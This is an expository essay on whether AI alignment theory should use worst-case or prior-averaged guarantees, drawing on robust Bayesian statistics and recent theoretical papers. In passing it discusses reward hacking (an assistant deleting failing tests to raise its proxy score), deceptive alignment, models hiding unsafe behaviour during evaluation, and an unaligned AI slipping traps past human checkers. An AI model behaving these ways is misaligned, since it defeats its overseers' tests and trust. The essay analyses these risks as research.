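# Worst-case or prior-weighted guarantees for AI alignment: what robust Bayesian statistics says

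## What a guarantee about an unknown reward function says

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Theorists usually represent what people want with a *reward function*, which gives a numerical score to each outcome or action. Nobody knows people's true reward function, because preferences are intricate, people state them badly, and a system can learn only so much from records of their choices. Theorists therefore prove guarantees about how well any system can do without knowing it. Some guarantees hold for every reward function that might be the right one, while others hold on average, given a probability for each candidate. Statisticians have faced the same choice since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of them, the robust Bayesians, work instead with a whole set of probability assignments and examine how much the answer depends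 on which one is right.

### Rewards, policies and regret

A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing program. The assistant's users may have either of two reward functions. Under the *fix-only* function, they want the smallest change that works, and under *tidy-up*, they also want cleaner code around the fault. The assistant can patch the faulty line, rewrite the whole module, or patch the line and ask before changing anything else.

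| Response | Reward under fix-only | Reward under tidy-up |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 0 | 10 |
| Patch and ask | 7 | 7 |

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its actions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe in general terms how a policy leads to reward. A policy $\pi$, run in an environment $\rho$, produces an outcome $o$ with probability $\rho(o \mid \pi)$. The true reward function $r^*$ scores that outcome between −1 and 1, and the policy's value is the average score, $\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o)$. The system has no access to $r^*$, so it optimizes a specified or learned stand-in, the *proxy reward* $\hat r$. Marklund and colleagues assume it can find the policy with the highest average proxy reward. For a coding assistant, the proxy might be the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on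 a program) that pass, or the output of a neural network that developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. An assistant could maximize the number of passing tests and still rewrite a whole module for users who wanted one line changed.

*Loss* measures how bad an action is under a given reward function. The simplest loss is the reward with its sign reversed. *Regret* is how far an action's reward falls short of the highest reward any policy could get under the same reward function. In the table, the best score is 10 under either function, so patching has a regret of 0 for fix-only users and 10 for tidy-up users, while asking has a regret of 3 for both.

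Worst-case regret and worst-case raw reward can favor different responses. Suppose tidy-up users are hard to please and score every response 10 points lower. Regret doesn't change, because the best available response also drops by 10, so asking still has the smallest worst-case regret. But the worst-case raw reward is now −3 for asking, −10 for patching and 0 for rewriting, so a designer who guards against the worst raw score would rewrite. The two measures agree if the designer instead averages over the reward functions using a single probability distribution. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the average of the best attainable reward is then the same whichever rule is chosen, so the rule with the lowest average regret also has the highest average reward.

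### The worst case and the average

An assistant usually has some evidence to go on. Suppose it can read an earlier remark by the user, and that such remarks point to the right reward function 80 per cent of the time. A *decision rule* $\delta$ then assigns an action to each possible remark. Its *risk* under a reward function $r$, in the sense that Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives the term, is the loss averaged over the data $x$ that one would see if $r$ were true:

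$$R(r,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid r}\big[L(r,\delta(x))\big].$$

So each rule has one risk for each reward function. With regret as the loss and the scores from the table above, four of the rules available to the assistant compare as follows.

| Rule | Risk under fix-only | Risk under tidy-up | Average if 20% of users are tidy-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Always ask | 3 | 3 | 3 |
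| Follow the remark (patch or rewrite) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch on a fix-only remark, ask on a tidy-up remark | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.36 |

No rule has the lowest risk in both columns, and a designer needs some way to boil two risks down to one figure. The worst-case criterion takes the larger of them. The *minimax rule* is the rule whose largest risk is smallest, and the value it attains, the minimax risk, is

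$$\min_\delta \max_r R(r,\delta).$$

Here that value is 2, and the assistant attains it when it follows the remark.

The prior-weighted criterion needs a *prior*, a probability distribution $\pi$ over the reward functions that the designer fixes before seeing the data (statisticians use the same letter $\pi$ for a prior that alignment researchers use for a policy). A rule's *Bayes risk* is its risk averaged over the prior, and the best attainable value is

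$$\min_\delta \sum_r \pi(r)\,R(r,\delta).$$

If the prior puts 20 per cent on tidy-up, the rule that patches on one remark and asks on the other has the lowest average risk, 1.36. A designer who trusts the 20 per cent and uses this rule expects to lose 0.64 fewer points per request than by following the remark. But if the users turn out to want tidying, the risk is 4.4 instead of 2.

### Guarantees and impossibility results

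An upper bound on loss guarantees that at least one rule keeps its loss below the stated amount, and producing such a rule is enough to prove it. A *lower bound* is an impossibility result. It says that no rule can push the loss below the stated amount, so its proof has to cover every possible rule.

In the coding example, following the remark proves the upper bound of 2. For the matching lower bound, imagine that the two reward functions are equally likely. After either remark, the function it points to has a probability of 0.8, and the three actions then have average losses of 2, 3 and 8. Every rule therefore averages at least 2 across the two functions, and the larger of two risks is never below their average. (The even split is a *least favourable prior*, one under which even the best rule has the highest Bayes risk.)

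A worst-case lower bound means that each rule does badly under some reward function, which may differ from rule to rule. For example, always patching fails tidy-up users, while always rewriting fails fix-only users. The bound doesn't imply that any one reward function defeats every rule, since an assistant built for that function alone would have no regret under it. It also doesn't imply that losses are usually high. In the example, the Bayes risk can be 1.36 while the worst-case bound is 2.

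Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove a worst-case guarantee and the corresponding impossibility result in a single theorem. In their setting, a reward function labels each response to a prompt as good or bad, and the true function belongs to a known class. A reference model, such as a language model before alignment training, produces a good response to almost any prompt with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner receives $m$ prompts, each with $k$ sampled responses labeled good or bad. On a new prompt, it must pick a good response from $k$ fresh samples. The class is learnable if some algorithm can keep the error rate on new prompts at or below any chosen $\epsilon$, except with probability at most $\delta$ over the training sample.

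A sample of $k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ responses contains a good one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If one response in ten is good ($\gamma = 0.1$) and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance that the sample contains no good response ($\epsilon = 0.01$), 47 candidates are enough. Recognizing the good one is harder. The theorist fixes the algorithm, $k$ and $m$ first, and the guarantee must then hold for every reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference model that meets the $\gamma$ condition.

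Whether such a promise is possible depends on the *alignment dimension* of the class. Take a list of $d$ items, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. There are $2^d$ ways to pick one response from each pair as the good one. The class *shatters* the list if, for each of these ways, it contains a function that marks the picked responses good and the others bad. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the class shatters, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if this length is finite. The coding assistant's two reward functions, reduced to good and bad, have dimension 1. They disagree about patching and rewriting, so they shatter a list of one item, but shattering a list of two would take at least four functions. Every finite class is learnable for the same reason, since shattering a list of $d$ items takes at least $2^d$ functions.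 When the dimension is infinite, the class shatters lists of any length, and on such a list the verdicts already seen give no information about the rest. So for any sample size, there is some reward function in the class for which the learner has to guess.

Marklund and colleagues derive an impossibility result by averaging over a prior. They treat $r^*$ as a random draw from the prior and use the *mutual information* $I(r^*;\hat r)$, in bits, to measure how much the proxy $\hat r$ reveals about it. If a designer conveys preferences to the system in a message of $k$ bits, then $k \ge I(r^*;\hat r)$. Under their assumptions, a safe proxy requires more bits than any designer could realistically supply. Both the policy's value and the mutual information are averages, so the strength of the bound depends on how widely the prior spreads. If the prior put all its weight on one reward function,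 the mutual information would be zero and the designer would have nothing to communicate.

### What people want and what training produces

A probability distribution over reward functions can express uncertainty about what people want or about the goal that a trained system ends up with. The 20 per cent in the coding example is a claim about users, so a survey of users could correct it. The chance that training has produced an assistant whose goal is to pass tests by any means is a claim about the training process, which a survey of users would not settle.

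In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write $f$ for the human value function and $g$ for the value function that training leaves in the agent. In their simplest model, training ensures only that $f$ and $g$ disagree on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the possible states of the world. They call $g$ catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit, whatever method the agent uses to optimize $g$. When people rank some states above others but regard none as perfect, a catastrophic $g$ can satisfy this bound if and only if $\beta$ is at least one divided by the number of states, which is just large enough to allow disagreement about a single state.

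In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score the four possible states 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that scores the crash 1.0 but agrees on the other three states disagrees with people on only a quarter of the states, yet it steers for the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and training would have to keep disagreement below about 0.1 per cent, which rules out an error on even one state. The requirement is looser if people count some states as perfect. With 99 perfect states among 1,000 (and at least three different scores in use), a catastrophic $g$ can pass only once $\beta$ reaches 10 per cent.

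These theorems prove that a catastrophic $g$ exists but give no probability for it. Training that meets the condition might produce such a $g$ nearly always or almost never, and we would need a distribution over $g$ to tell which. Each theorem fixes the human function $f$, so widening or narrowing a prior about what people want would not help determine how often training goes wrong.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, $r^*$ and the proxy reward function are both random, and they show how much the outcome can depend on the distribution of the proxy alone. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random policy falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function, such as an untrained neural network that scores camera images, would probably rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Uncertainty about $r^*$ is the same in both cases. Marklund and colleagues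 use the average values of these two baselines to define catastrophe, taking the best policy and the best reward function that anyone could choose without knowing $r^*$. A system is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between those two averages.

### Between one prior and all priors

A designer who cannot defend a figure of exactly 20 per cent may still be confident that the share of tidy-up users lies between 10 and 30 per cent. Robust Bayesians express such knowledge as a *class of priors*, $\Gamma$, which contains every prior compatible with what the designer knows. (In the popular ε-contamination class, each member mixes a base prior with a small dose of some other distribution.) They can report how the answer varies over the class, or, if someone has to act, use the *Γ-minimax rule*, which attains

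$$\min_\delta \max_{\pi \in \Gamma} \sum_r \pi(r)\,R(r,\delta).$$

For shares between 10 and 30 per cent, the rule that patches or asks has a Bayes risk between 0.98 and 1.74, and no other rule has a lower maximum. If $\Gamma$ contains only the prior of 20 per cent, the formula becomes the prior-weighted criterion, with a value of 1.36. If $\Gamma$ contains all priors, it becomes the worst-case criterion, with a value of 2, because some prior then puts all its weight on the reward function for which the rule does worst. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, accordingly places the approach between the Bayesian and the minimax schools. However, a much smaller class can also give the worst-case answer. Once $\Gamma$ includes a tidy-up share of 37 per cent, the best rule is to follow the remark and the value is already 2.

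Abraham Wald established the minimax criterion in statistics with his 1950 decision theory. A year later Herbert Robbins proposed guarding against the worst prior in a restricted family, and I. J. Good discussed the same idea in 1952. In the 1980s James Berger argued for robustness as a general standard. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes his position that an answer is good only if it is close to the Bayesian answer for any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data. Berger later described the field in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs".

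## The case for worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee does not depend on a prior, so disputing a prior cannot invalidate it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes, because its task is to show that certain failures will not happen. Most AI research measures average performance, by which a success rate of 99.9 per cent looks excellent. Navaie is more concerned with the other 0.1 per cent, since a single failure could be an irreversible catastrophe. Random testing can easily miss failures this rare. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

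Aircraft designers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. They can defend that target with accident records and a good understanding of how parts fail. Navaie doesn't propose such a figure for AI, because alignment has no comparable records and the systems keep changing. A model might also hide unsafe behavior during evaluation, which would make a good test record weak evidence of what it will do later. The best reason to do without a prior is probably that the evidence that would normally support one is missing or unreliable.

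### Reasons for assuming the worst

People assume the worst in alignment for different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) separates several that he thinks researchers often confuse. Some support a minimax theorem, and others are really claims about a probability distribution.

Worst-case guarantees make sense when an opponent is optimizing against us. Suppose an unaligned AI proposes plans and ten smart people check them for hidden traps. Even though harmful plans are a tiny fraction of all plans, the AI will probably find one that the checkers miss, because it isn't choosing at random. The minimax formula fits this situation well, since the opponent sees the defense before picking the most harmful option. But the opponent chooses only the plan, not what people want, so this argument justifies taking a maximum over plans or inputs. A theorem that takes the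 maximum over people's reward functions needs a different justification.

A different worry is that most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris's example is the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal) than to robust alignment. In this argument, training tends to find a bad model because most of the models it could find are bad, not because anyone wants one. If half of them were aligned, the chance of a good result would be about half. Anyone who doubts the argument would therefore need to dispute the distribution of models, which a minimax theorem would not settle.

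Cryptographers assume the worst because they want general solutions. They know that usually nobody is listening, but they design codes for a world in which a spy reads every message because a code that works there also works everywhere else. Similarly, some alignment researchers design training methods on the assumption that they will have no tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. This reasoning supports minimax upper bounds however likely the worst case is. It gives much less support to lower bounds, because a solution to the hardest version of a problem carries over to easier versions and an impossibility result does not. Shlegeris would defend a pessimistic assumption only until someone convinced him that it makes the problem impossible. After that, a researcher has good reason to relax it.

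Researchers may also study bad scenarios because their work matters most there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, $p$, is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty. A little extra progress then raises $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50 per cent and 0.0099 when it is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work is therefore worth about 25 times as much in a world with even odds as in one that is nearly safe or nearly doomed. It follows that people who put the risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and people who put it higher should prepare for better ones. A minimax rule would have everyone prepare for the most hopeless world, where extra work achieves almost nothing.

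Shlegeris also mentions problems in which many unlikely things could go wrong. A hundred independent failures with a 1 per cent chance each give a 63 per cent chance of at least one, so it can be worth preventing them all. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to him that people also tend to plan too optimistically. Both are reasons to correct a probability estimate rather than to abandon probabilities.

### How optimization makes rare errors common

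The argument that a capable AI acts as an adversary doesn't require it to be hostile. It needs four premises:

1. The proxy reward overrates some outcomes.
2. Ordinary behavior seldom produces those outcomes, so the system does well in average-case tests.
3. The system can search widely for outcomes with a high proxy reward and bring them about.
4. The outcomes with the very highest proxy reward are among the overrated ones.

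If all four are true, the system will mostly produce overrated outcomes, however rare they were before. Suppose that 2 per cent of a coding assistant's attempted repairs just delete the failing test, and that these attempts get the highest proxy reward. A user who takes the first attempt has a 2 per cent chance of a deleted test. If the assistant makes 10 attempts and submits the one with the highest proxy reward, the chance is 18 per cent, and with 100 attempts it is 87 per cent.

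*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgments. A model gives each of two ordinary outputs with probability 0.49 and a third with probability 0.02. The reward depends partly on how acceptable an output is (a weight of 0.6) and partly on a spurious feature (a weight of 0.4). Across the model's usual outputs, reward and acceptability go together, so a developer who checked a sample would find the reward informative. But the rare output has the highest reward, thanks to the spurious feature. Training turns the original policy $\pi_0$ into

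$$\pi_\lambda(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ lets the model move further from its original behavior. Each ordinary output starts out 24.5 times as common as the rare one. Since the natural logarithm of 24.5 is about 3.2, the rare output overtakes an ordinary one when $\lambda$ falls below their difference in reward divided by 3.2. For a difference of 0.1, that happens at a $\lambda$ of about 0.03.

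The premise about the highest proxy rewards is the most disputable, because it depends on how the errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models stronger optimization by looking only at outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.) If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings an average of half a point of true reward, so optimizing harder still helps. But if the error has much heavier tails than the true reward, an extreme proxy reward nearly always comes from an extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimization goes from useful to useless, and can become harmful, as the error's tail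 gets heavier relative to the true reward's.

The adversary argument therefore does involve a distribution. Defenders of worst-case guarantees can reply that ordinary samples don't reveal the distribution's tail. A developer who has seen 1,000 typical repairs knows little about the strangest repair in a billion, and a capable optimizer might select that one. A guarantee that assumes a light tail is hard to trust without evidence about the tail.

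A proxy maximizer is also a milder opponent than the one in the minimax formula, because it seeks the highest proxy reward, which need not be the lowest true reward. The assistant that deletes a test leaves the bug in place, but it gains nothing by erasing the rest of the program. A weak optimizer may not even find the outcomes that the proxy overrates, and in Marklund and colleagues' model, a sufficient limit on a system's capability prevents catastrophe.

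In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) rejects average-case analysis for advanced AI. Programmers use quicksort, a sorting method that is slow on a few lists, because it is fast on average. But Yao argues that a highly capable system with the wrong objective will search for the rare bad cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". The stakes also matter, since at 1,000 decisions a second, one catastrophic error per billion decisions would still mean a catastrophe about every 12 days.

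Yao's argument applies to systems whose objectives are wrong, but a designer may not know whether a given system's objectives are wrong. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer decides what information to give an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The designer can maximize a weighted sum of the worst-case and best-case payoffs, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ can stand for the probability of misalignment. Suppose a company can show a coding assistant its whole code base, for a payoff of 10 if the assistant is aligned and −100 if it isn't. Showing it only the failing file gives payoffs of 6 and −1 instead. Sharing everything gives the higher weighted sum if $\alpha$ is below 3.9 per cent. Under a pure worst-case rule, the company shares only the file, even if the chance of misalignment is one in a million.

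### Training is not an adversary

A misaligned AI may search for gaps in its developers' safeguards, but the process that trained it does not. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its training error. Shlegeris points out that this process isn't trying to harm anyone, so if some rare models could pass through training and then cause a disaster, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

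The distinction affects which precautions are worth taking. Suppose training produces a misaligned model one time in 100, and such a model will exploit any loophole it can find. Closing nine out of ten loopholes leaves the risk near 1 per cent, because the model will use the tenth. Making misaligned models half as common halves the risk. Worst-case reasoning therefore suits the loopholes, while the frequency of misaligned models is better described by a probability. The theorems of Cross and colleagues do not specify this frequency.

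Still, gradient descent doesn't draw models at random. If models that cheat get a higher training reward than honest ones, training will favor them, much as it favored the rare output in the three-output example. Bad models could then be common even though nobody was looking for them. Researchers would have to study the models that training produces to find out how common they are.

According to a theorem by Yao, the robustly safe policies that a common type of neural network can represent have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that they occupy no volume in the network's parameter space. This does not show that training will miss them, because training has its own distribution over parameters, which can put all its probability on a set with no volume. For example, a line has zero area in a plane, yet gradient descent on the function $y^2$ leads from every starting point toward the line $y=0$.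 Another of Yao's theorems, about learning from finite data, requires the safe set to have measure zero under the learner's prior. Zero volume guarantees this only if the prior has a density over the parameters, so that no set with zero volume has positive probability.

The proof of zero volume also has a gap. Yao argues that a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe, and infers that the safe networks take up no volume. This doesn't follow. For example, every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet the irrationals account for the entire length of the number line. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Although it used simpler policies and perhaps a looser standard of safety, 0.372 per cent of its 50,000 random linear policies, or about one in 270, had a hazard probability below the 1 per cent safety threshold before any training.

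### How much communication agreement requires

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what to value. His model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task $j$ has a finite number of possible states, at most $D$, and an objective $f_j$ that scores every state between 0 and 1. For a chatbot, the objectives might include helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent can tell some states apart but not others. The agents exchange messages, such as ratings or safety flags, and use them to rule out states. They agree once every pair of agents $i$ and $k$ satisfies

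$$\Pr\big(|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta$$

for every task, where $\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent $i$ expects given what it knows. The criterion itself allows a small probability of failure, $\delta$. The worst case concerns the tasks and the agents' initial beliefs.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents with a common prior cannot disagree if they all know one another's estimates. Nayebi drops the common prior, since a person and an AI may start from different beliefs. He measures the difference by a *prior distance* $\nu$, which is zero when the agents share a prior. He still assumes that the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate.

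Even so, Nayebi's general lower bound implies that for some objectives and priors, every communication protocol needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. If we set the unknown constant factor to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, then 5 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01 give about 3,300 bits, roughly a short paragraph of text. A million objectives would give about 80 megabytes, which is still easy for computers to send. The cost gets out of hand when the number of objectives grows with the number of states. If 100 yes-or-no facts make up a state, there are about $10^{30}$ states, and a separate objective for each would take more than $10^{32}$ bits.

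Nayebi concludes from this that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable, and that people should settle on a small set of objectives instead. The conclusion depends on how many separate objectives human values contain, since the bound grows only in proportion to that number, $M$.

An earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves the bound with one kind of task. Every agent holds a random whole number from a known range, and the agents must agree on a scaled sum of the numbers. The agents in this hard case have a common prior, and the proof averages over it, just as the proof for the coding assistant gave its two reward functions even odds. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, one agent must send another at least 6 bits about its number. Nayebi then adds up this minimum over all pairs of agents, which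 produces the factor $N^2$.

That last step counts some messages more than once. The agents could report their numbers to a coordinator, who would send back the total. With 1,000 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, 17-bit messages are precise enough, so the whole exchange takes about 34,000 bits, whereas counting 6 bits for every pair gives 3 million. The quadratic growth therefore needs a different proof. The dependence on $M$ seems better supported, because the tasks' numbers are unrelated and a message about one task carries no information about another.

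Nayebi gets stronger lower bounds by restricting the protocols. If each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and they first build a common prior by a particular method, they need at least on the order of $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, where $D$ is now the size of the smallest task. For agents with limited computing power that learn about one another by sampling, he constructs a task in which a rare state makes the number of samples grow as $e^D$. With 100 states, that is more than $10^{43}$ samples.

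He also proves upper bounds. In his algorithm, the agents talk until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, adopt it, and continue until they agree. With unlimited computing power they need at most on the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. For the same 5 objectives and 10 agents, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is $5 \times 10^{15}$, against 3,300 bits in the general lower bound. The two bounds leave a great deal of room for the true cost. For agents with limited computing power, the algorithm can take exponential time. Nayebi works out a case with two agents, one task and generous tolerances, in which the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this figure comes from an upper bound for one protocol, so a better protocol might need far fewer steps.

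| Nayebi's result | Which tasks and priors? | Which protocols? |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | At least one set | All |
| Lower bound that grows with $D$ | At least one set | All that shift beliefs gradually and build a common prior by the given method |
| Exponential sampling cost | At least one, possibly different for each protocol | All of the given sampling type |
| Upper bound, unlimited computing power | All | The one in the algorithm |
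| Upper bound, limited computing power | All | The one in the algorithm |

Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high proxy reward in ways people don't want, is inevitable when the number of states is large. He recommends that overseers concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. The lower bounds behind his conclusion show that some tasks are infeasible to cover completely, but not that every reward function in use belongs to such a task.

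In a June 2026 talk on the same work, Nayebi said he studies ideal agents because we should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even for them. This reasoning is sound for any one task, since real people and AI systems won't do better than perfect reasoners. But the tasks we care about may be easier than the ones in the proofs, because Nayebi's hard case consists of unrelated objectives, while human values overlap a good deal. For example, a coding assistant that learns that its user dislikes unrequested changes to one file has also learned something about the user's preferences for other files.

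## The case for averaging over a prior

Bayesians object that a worst-case criterion treats tidy-up users the same whether they make up half of a coding assistant's users or one in a million. They also argue that anyone who chooses consistently and doesn't waste information already acts as if they had a prior, even if they reject priors.

### Consistent choices

In 1954 Leonard Savage listed conditions that consistent preferences should meet. One is that the choice between two options must not depend on which other options are available. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions acts as if maximizing average utility under a single probability distribution.

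Minimax regret violates this condition. Suppose patching scores 10 with fix-only users and 3 with tidy-up users, while asking scores 5 and 6. If the assistant must pick one response without randomizing, it patches, because the worst-case regret is 3 for patching and 5 for asking. Now suppose it learns to rewrite modules, which scores 0 and 12. The worst-case regrets become 9 for patching, 6 for asking and 10 for rewriting, so the assistant switches from patching to asking because of an option it doesn't take. Averaging over a fixed prior can't cause this switch, because the average reward of patching or asking doesn't depend on which other responses are available.

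Another advantage of a Bayes rule is that, if it looks best before the data arrive, it still looks best afterwards. Lim and Park explain that this may not be true of a minimax rule. In the original coding example, the minimax rule is to follow the user's remark. Suppose a designer adopts it but thinks that 20 per cent of users want tidying. After a tidy-up remark, the designer should put the chance that the user wants tidying at 50 per cent. Rewriting then has an average regret of 5 and asking only 3, so the designer will want to abandon the rule and ask. Lim and Park compare this to a regulator who publishes conditions for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that meets them.

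The best-known objection to Savage's conditions comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference* (Bickel, 2012) describes Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. A cautious person may prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies the opposite. A strict Bayesian has to call this pair of preferences a mistake. Those who find it reasonable need more than one probability distribution, but they don't need the extreme caution of a minimax rule.

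### Rules that no other rule beats

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is never higher and is lower under at least one reward function. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. With two possible remarks and three responses, the coding assistant has nine rules that don't randomize. Always asking is inadmissible because its risk is 3 under both reward functions, while following the remark has a risk of 2. Following the remark also dominates three other rules. Each of the remaining five has the lowest Bayes risk for some range of priors.

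| Share of tidy-up users | Best rule | Risk under fix-only | Risk under tidy-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9.7% | Always patch | 0 | 10 |
| 9.7% to 36.8% | Patch on a fix-only remark, ask on a tidy-up remark | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 36.8% to 63.2% | Follow the remark | 2 | 2 |
| 63.2% to 90.3% | Ask on a fix-only remark, rewrite on a tidy-up remark | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Above 90.3% | Always rewrite | 10 | 0 |

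This is an instance of Wald's *complete class theorem*. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state it for finitely many possible truths (here, reward functions) and finite losses. Under these conditions, every admissible (undominated) rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each possible truth positive probability is admissible. A designer who avoids dominated rules therefore acts as if they had a prior, even if they refuse to state one.

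Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2017) gives a geometric proof. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its risk under fix-only on the horizontal axis and its risk under tidy-up on the vertical axis. Randomizing between rules fills in the space between the points, and the admissible rules lie along the lower-left edge of the resulting shape. For a given prior, all points with the same Bayes risk lie on a straight line. As this line moves up from the origin, the first point of the shape it touches is a Bayes rule. Changing the prior tilts the line, so it touches the edge somewhere else.

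Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, uses admissibility to present his theory as a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose methods avoid priors. Bayes rules are also easier to find. Rougier proves that it is enough to pick the action with the lowest expected loss given the observed data. With 20 possible remarks and three possible responses, there are about 3.5 billion rules to compare, but a Bayesian who has read the remark only has to compare the three responses.

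But the theorem does not help choose the prior. Always patching is admissible even though its risk is 10 for tidy-up users. Rougier also warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. For example, always patching is much worse for tidy-up users than always asking. So a Bayes rule with a bad prior can do more harm than an inadmissible rule.

The link also weakens when there are infinitely many reward functions. Under regularity conditions, admissible rules are limits of Bayes rules, and under stricter ones they are Bayes rules for "improper" priors, whose total probability is infinite. But Duanmu and Roy show that if the space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and risks vary continuously on it, a rule is Bayes if and only if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Reward functions that score finitely many outcomes between −1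 and 1 form a compact space, so the result applies to them if small changes in the scores change the probabilities of the data only slightly.

### One unlikely reward function

Bayesians complain that one implausible possibility can determine the minimax rule. Suppose a few users have frozen their code before a release, so that any change without permission has a regret of 100, while asking has none. If the assistant doesn't randomize, its minimax rule is to ask every time, which raises the risk for everyone else from 2 to 3, however rare frozen projects are. A Bayesian who thinks fix-only and tidy-up users are equally common would ask every time only if more than one user in 101 had frozen code.

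A designer could leave frozen projects off the list of possibilities, but that would amount to giving them a probability of zero.

Defenders of minimax can answer with a distinction Bickel takes from Ellsberg between pessimists, who overestimate the chance of the worst case, and conservatives, who only act as if it will happen. A conservative designer may know that frozen projects are rare and still prefer to ask. Bickel thinks Bayesian methods can do better when the prior is close to the truth, but that a prior far from the truth can cause severe bias.

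### The simplex method

The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, is a famous example of an algorithm with a misleading worst case. It solves *linear programs*, problems that maximize a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. A factory that wants the most profit from limited labor and materials can often state its problem this way. The possible plans form a many-sided solid with the best plan at one of its corners, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner toward it. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty slightly deformed a cube to produce linear programs on which one version of the method takes exponentially many steps. Researchers have since found similar examples for almost every major version.

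Averaging over random linear programs gives a much better result, but real linear programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, therefore combine the two approaches. An adversary first picks any input $x$, and random noise $g$ of relative size $\sigma$ then changes its numbers slightly. If $C(x)$ is the number of steps the algorithm takes, the three measures are

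$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worst case:}\quad & \max_x C(x)\\
\text{average case:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,[C(x)]\\
\text{smoothed:}\quad & \max_x \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\big[C(x+\sigma\|x\|g)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed number of steps for one simplex method is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$. Their original bound grew as $\sigma^{-30}$, so halving the noise level $\sigma$ multiplied it by about a billion. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced this growth to $\sigma^{-1/2}$, so halving $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by about 1.4. They also proved that no simplex method can have a substantially better dependence on $\sigma$.

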